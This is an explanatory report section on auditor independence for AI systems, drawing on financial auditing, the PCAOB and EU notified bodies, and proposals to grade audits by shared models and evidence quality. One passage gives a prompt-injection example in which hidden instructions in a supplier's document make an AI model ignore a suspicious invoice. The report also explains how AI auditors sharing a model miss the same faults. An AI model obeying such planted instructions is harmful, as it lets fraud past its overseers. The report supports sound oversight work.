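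### Changing who pays

A regulator can collect audit fees and pay auditors from a central pool, or it can fund audits through a levy on every company in an industry. Either way, a company cannot offer more money for a more favorable report. But if the company still chooses its auditor, auditors have almost as much reason to please it as before. In bond ratings and factory inspections, changing who paid had only a modest effect on its own.

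Insurers could also fund audits. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it should want an accurate audit. However, it cares mainly about losses it would have to cover, and some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to failures of AI products in everyday use than to the deeply uncertain dangers of developing frontier models. An insurer's auditor might test thoroughly for faulty medical advice but barely examine whether a model could escape human control.

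Cost is probably not the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic audit of a frontier company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one $1 million or more, and continuous checking several million dollars a year. Even a small levy could therefore pay for many more audits than happen now. They do not recommend a particular way of paying because few studies have tested the alternatives, but in January 2026 they called for progress on them by the end of the year.

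### Repeating the auditor's work

Backchecks, in which an overseer repeats some audits, raise q, the chance that an auditor who softens its findings is caught. In the earlier example of a firm auditing hiring software, honest reporting was more profitable for the firm only when q exceeded 16%. If an overseer repeated one audit in five, and a repeat exposed softened findings four times out of five, q would be 0.2 × 0.8, or exactly 16%. For a client worth five times as much to the firm, the threshold was 80%, so the overseer would have to repeat every audit just to reach it.

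Advance notice makes an inspection or audit less reliable. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, patients at 205 English hospitals noticed cleaner conditions during inspection periods. A company that expects a repeat audit may likewise behave better than usual while the audit takes place.

Two auditors can reach different conclusions even when both are honest. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60% of the time. Training and peer review made such inspectors more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. AI auditors mostly devise their own methods, so an overseer would need to know how often honest auditors disagree before punishing any of them for disagreeing. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring this by checking whether auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions.

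### Rotation and limits on other services

Rotation requires a company to change its auditor after a set period, or the audit firm to change the partner in charge. It limits how much the auditor stands to gain from keeping the client, because the work has an end date. A new auditor also has no earlier decisions to defend. Changing only the partner reduces that gain much less, since the firm still wants to keep the client.

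A ban on selling other services to the audited party also lowers V. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which emissions-testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the standard. In another, financial auditors did worse work for clients that seemed willing to buy other services from them later. A third study, however, found no such effect on independent expert reports about takeover targets.

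The finding about later purchases exposes a weakness in temporary bans. Under the EU's 12-month wait, for example, an auditor can still hope during the audit to win a consulting contract once the wait ends. A ban on other services also doesn't cover access to a company's next model, which may be the most valuable thing the company can offer a specialist AI evaluator.

### Disclosure and the right to publish

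Disclosing an auditor's interests does not change its incentives, so Brundage and colleagues also propose firmer rules. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, people moving between companies and auditors would have to wait before working on an audit, and no auditor could depend heavily on one client.

A limit on the share of an auditor's fees that can come from one client would be hard to apply. Other professions typically set it at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so a firm that audited only the leading AI companies would probably exceed either limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI auditing may need a higher limit.

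A protected right to publish means that the company cannot block the auditor's report or edit its findings, so other experts can check the work. On its own, though, this right can also give the company more reason to avoid strict auditors, because it cannot suppress a bad report. The problem largely disappears if the law makes every auditor publish, or if someone other than the company picks the auditor.

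Redactions need a separate rule, and Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over them to arbitration. When Anthropic removed most of METR's most informative evidence, an arbitrator could have judged whether each redaction protected the public or only the company. But the arbitrator would also have to see the redacted material, which a company may resist.

Raji and colleagues propose a registry where auditors would file their reports, with summaries open to the public or to approved readers. If filing were compulsory, a company could not commission three audits and reveal only the best one. They also cite an analysis of PwC's factory inspections, which had missed major violations. Because the inspections were confidential, other researchers and campaign groups could not verify them.

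### Financial auditing after Enron

The United States tried several of these reforms at once in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Congress passed it after the collapse of Enron, which had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while paying Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting. The Act banned auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and required them to rotate the partner leading each audit. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's executives to a committee of its outside directors. The company still pays the auditor, so this remains a mandated client-paid audit.

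The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that sets standards for these audits, inspects the firms that do them and can punish those that break the rules. Its inspections raise q, and its penalties raise L.

Studies summarised by Raji and colleagues suggest that the inspections help. One found that auditors the PCAOB could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, which mostly audited foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment would provide. A second study found that inspections improved quality by driving worse auditors out of the market. That helps investors, but it does not show that the remaining firms became more willing to criticise their clients.

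The evidence for rotation is weaker. One study found relatively few benefits from changing the lead partner, although companies corrected past accounts more often in the first two years after a change. New partners may have noticed errors that their predecessors had let pass.

The reforms also had drawbacks. Public companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the Act's financial reporting requirements, according to another study in the review. To encourage audit firms to fix problems, the PCAOB keeps some criticisms private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months, so investors cannot always tell which firms had problems.

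### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB gets most of its money from an annual fee on public companies and registered broker-dealers, according to a board member's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Because the fee is compulsory, a company cannot punish the board by refusing to pay. The government has more influence over the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members and must approve its budget and standards, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*.

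The PCAOB cut its budget from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and reduced the chair's salary by 52% and other board members' salaries by 42% (Auditor Liability Bulletin, *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026*, 2025). It has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, about 12% less than in 2025, but the SEC has not yet approved it (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026).

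The PCAOB is also changing how it oversees auditors. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

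None of this proves that audits or inspections have become worse. The board says it will overhaul its inspections to find problems sooner, and its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, describes the new plan as a return to basics. But Umesh also reports that enforcement will concentrate on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An auditor who slanted a report would then have less to fear if nobody happened to lose money. That approach would suit AI audits badly if their aim was to prevent a rare disaster.

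### Accreditation, certification and notified bodies

Accreditation can deter bad audits because an auditor can lose it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can withdraw accreditation from an auditor who approves a food supplier later linked to an outbreak of disease. Every scheme that Raji and colleagues surveyed required accreditation when the company chose and paid an outside auditor. But Gujarat also certified its auditors, and many still filed false readings, so accreditation is a weak deterrent when nobody checks the auditors' work.

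Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional body to licensing by the state. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers gave mixed results on whether stricter licensing improved quality, and licensing tends to reduce the supply of qualified people.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems, including requirements on impartiality. But Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) point out in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that it does not address whether the auditor relies on the same AI model as the client, or whether the client could have altered the evidence. A certificate also applies to an organisation's procedures rather than its products, so a company could hold one and still sell a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

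The EU uses "notified bodies" to check certain products before they go on sale. National governments designate these bodies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. Under the EU's AI Act, a notified body examines a system's technical documents and how the company developed it (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). The Act lets many developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems instead. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

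This arrangement failed to prevent a fraud by the French breast implant manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. The German company TÜV Rheinland, its notified body, had approved PIP's quality system. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

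PIP deceived its auditor, so the case does not show that TÜV Rheinland softened its findings to keep a client. A notified body that the government had picked and paid could also have missed the fraud if it had made the same announced visits and read the same documents. EU law now requires unannounced visits to makers of higher-risk medical devices. The equivalent for an AI system would be to test the version customers use, without telling the company when the test will happen.

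### Proposals for AI

Two proposals combine many of these reforms.

| | Raji and colleagues, 2022 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Preferably a regulator or accreditation body | Largely left open; standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a lenient one |
| Who pays | Preferably a central fund | Undecided at first; someone other than the company for high-assurance audits |
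| Who can audit | Approved auditors, including campaign groups, law firms and journalists | Accredited companies and nonprofits, with specialists as subcontractors |
| Who oversees auditors | A national oversight board, inside a public agency or separate from it | A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, with standards that governments approve |
| What the public sees | Summaries from a registry of reports, possibly on request | A standard summary of scope, confidence and conclusions |

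Raji and colleagues also propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help regulators decide what to audit. This would give companies less control over the scope of audits. But it could also send auditors to the wrong places, because people in poorer areas complain less about some problems, and many people never learn that an algorithm affected them.

Brundage and colleagues link independence to their four assurance levels. The first requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. The second adds waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on dependence on one client. The third requires that someone other than the company pay and that an oversight body receive the unredacted report. When they wrote, they considered the third level very difficult to achieve and the fourth infeasible. Their strongest rule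 on payment therefore applies only to these harder audits, although an outside body could just as easily pay for a basic audit now. They do call for urgent work on making the higher levels achievable.

A third idea is for the state to license private verifiers. The state would set a maximum acceptable risk, and the verifiers would work out how companies could stay within it and check whether they had. The state could penalise a verifier by revoking its licence. But if companies chose among competing verifiers, the lenient ones could win the most business, as in vehicle testing.

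Some proposals also offer AI companies protection from lawsuits in return for an audit. This would give a company more to gain from a clean report, which would increase the pressure on the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving broad protection in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

### When the auditor and the system share a model

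Auditors increasingly use AI systems to check other AI systems, which creates a kind of dependence that isn't financial. If both systems run on the same model, the auditor may miss the same faults as the audited system. For instance, if hidden instructions in a supplier's document trick one copy of a model into ignoring a suspicious invoice, they will probably trick another copy too.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on three scales.

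| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technical components in common | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation | Different version of the model, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs that the operator or provider could change |
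| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model, vendor and tools | Signed records with outside witnesses, so later changes show |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, which has enforceable access | No shared AI component, with records obtained separately | Records from hardware that proves which code produced them |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its scores, because an adversary needs only one weakness. An auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it used the audited system's model. If either side keeps its components secret, the second score cannot exceed 1.

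The protocol has seven steps. The auditor first lists the AI systems involved and what they can do. It then records who controls and pays each party, compares the parties' technical components, and grades every record that the conclusion will depend on. Next it tests how the audited system behaves, using tools that do not share that system's weaknesses. A named person, never an AI system, makes the final judgement, and the report gives all three scores. The report must also state how much of the evidence came with a clear account of what it covered, since even a perfectly secure record may describe only part of what happened.

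The effect of a shared model is easy to calculate. If the auditor and the audited system each miss a fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

chance that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Suppose the audited system and its auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% do (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16). Out of 100 faults, the system misses 20. An independent auditor would catch 16 of them, but the correlated one would catch only eight.

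Adding more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping. If n auditors have a correlation of ρ with one another, they provide the equivalent of n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] independent opinions. At a correlation of 0.5, nine auditors provide the equivalent of 1.8 independent opinions, and adding more can never raise that above two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes, so using models from different companies may not solve the problem. However, those judges were scoring AI-generated answers, and the correlation could be different in an audit.

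The protocol's results come from a model, not from measurements of real audits. In that model, an outside firm that uses the same AI model family as the audited system finds and reports 8.9% of missed faults in the worst case. An internal team with different technology and secure records finds and reports 51.6%. The comparison assumes that the internal team reports 60% of what it finds and the outside firm 90%. If the other assumptions hold, the internal team would stay ahead unless it reported less than about 10% of what it found. A company determined to hide its faults could well report less than that, so the result is a poor argument for keeping audits in-house.

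The first scale also has gaps. Ghanem and Al-Bander put notified bodies in the top grade, but manufacturers choose and pay these bodies, so they meet the protocol's own definition of grade 2. METR does not fit any grade, because it takes no fee from Anthropic but works there by invitation. METR also used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data for its assessment of the company. On the second scale, the protocol would mark METR down for this unless people or another company's model repeated the most important checks.

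### What independence costs

Qualified auditors are scarce, and strict rules on shares and past employment would exclude many experts who learned their skills at AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist groups and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including about 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. They would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead an audit, and would train academics to enlarge the pool.

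Frequent rotation also loses the knowledge auditors build up about a company. Raji and colleagues cite research linking better audits to experience with the same client, and note that an auditor may need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. An outside body could preserve that knowledge by assigning an auditor for several years, as long as the company had no say in renewing the contract.

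Each new auditor makes a company's secrets harder to protect, because more people see them and some may later work with its competitors. Companies can reduce the risk with monitored devices, secure rooms and limits on what each auditor sees. Some companies also approve individual auditors, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. A government agency could do the security checks instead, so that companies did not have to give this approval.

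Finally, the body that assigns or oversees auditors can also be captured. The government that appoints its board can cut its budget, and AI companies or auditors can fill it with their own people. Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove board members, that funding come from several sources and that many seats go to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Several contributors to their proposal work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which the new body would oversee. Their expertise is useful, but experts can also recommend weaker audits, as accounting firms did when they advised auditors to give no opinion on duties that the European Commission was investigating. If the overseer published every assignment and the results of its backchecks, outsiders could at least see whether lenient auditors were getting more of the work.
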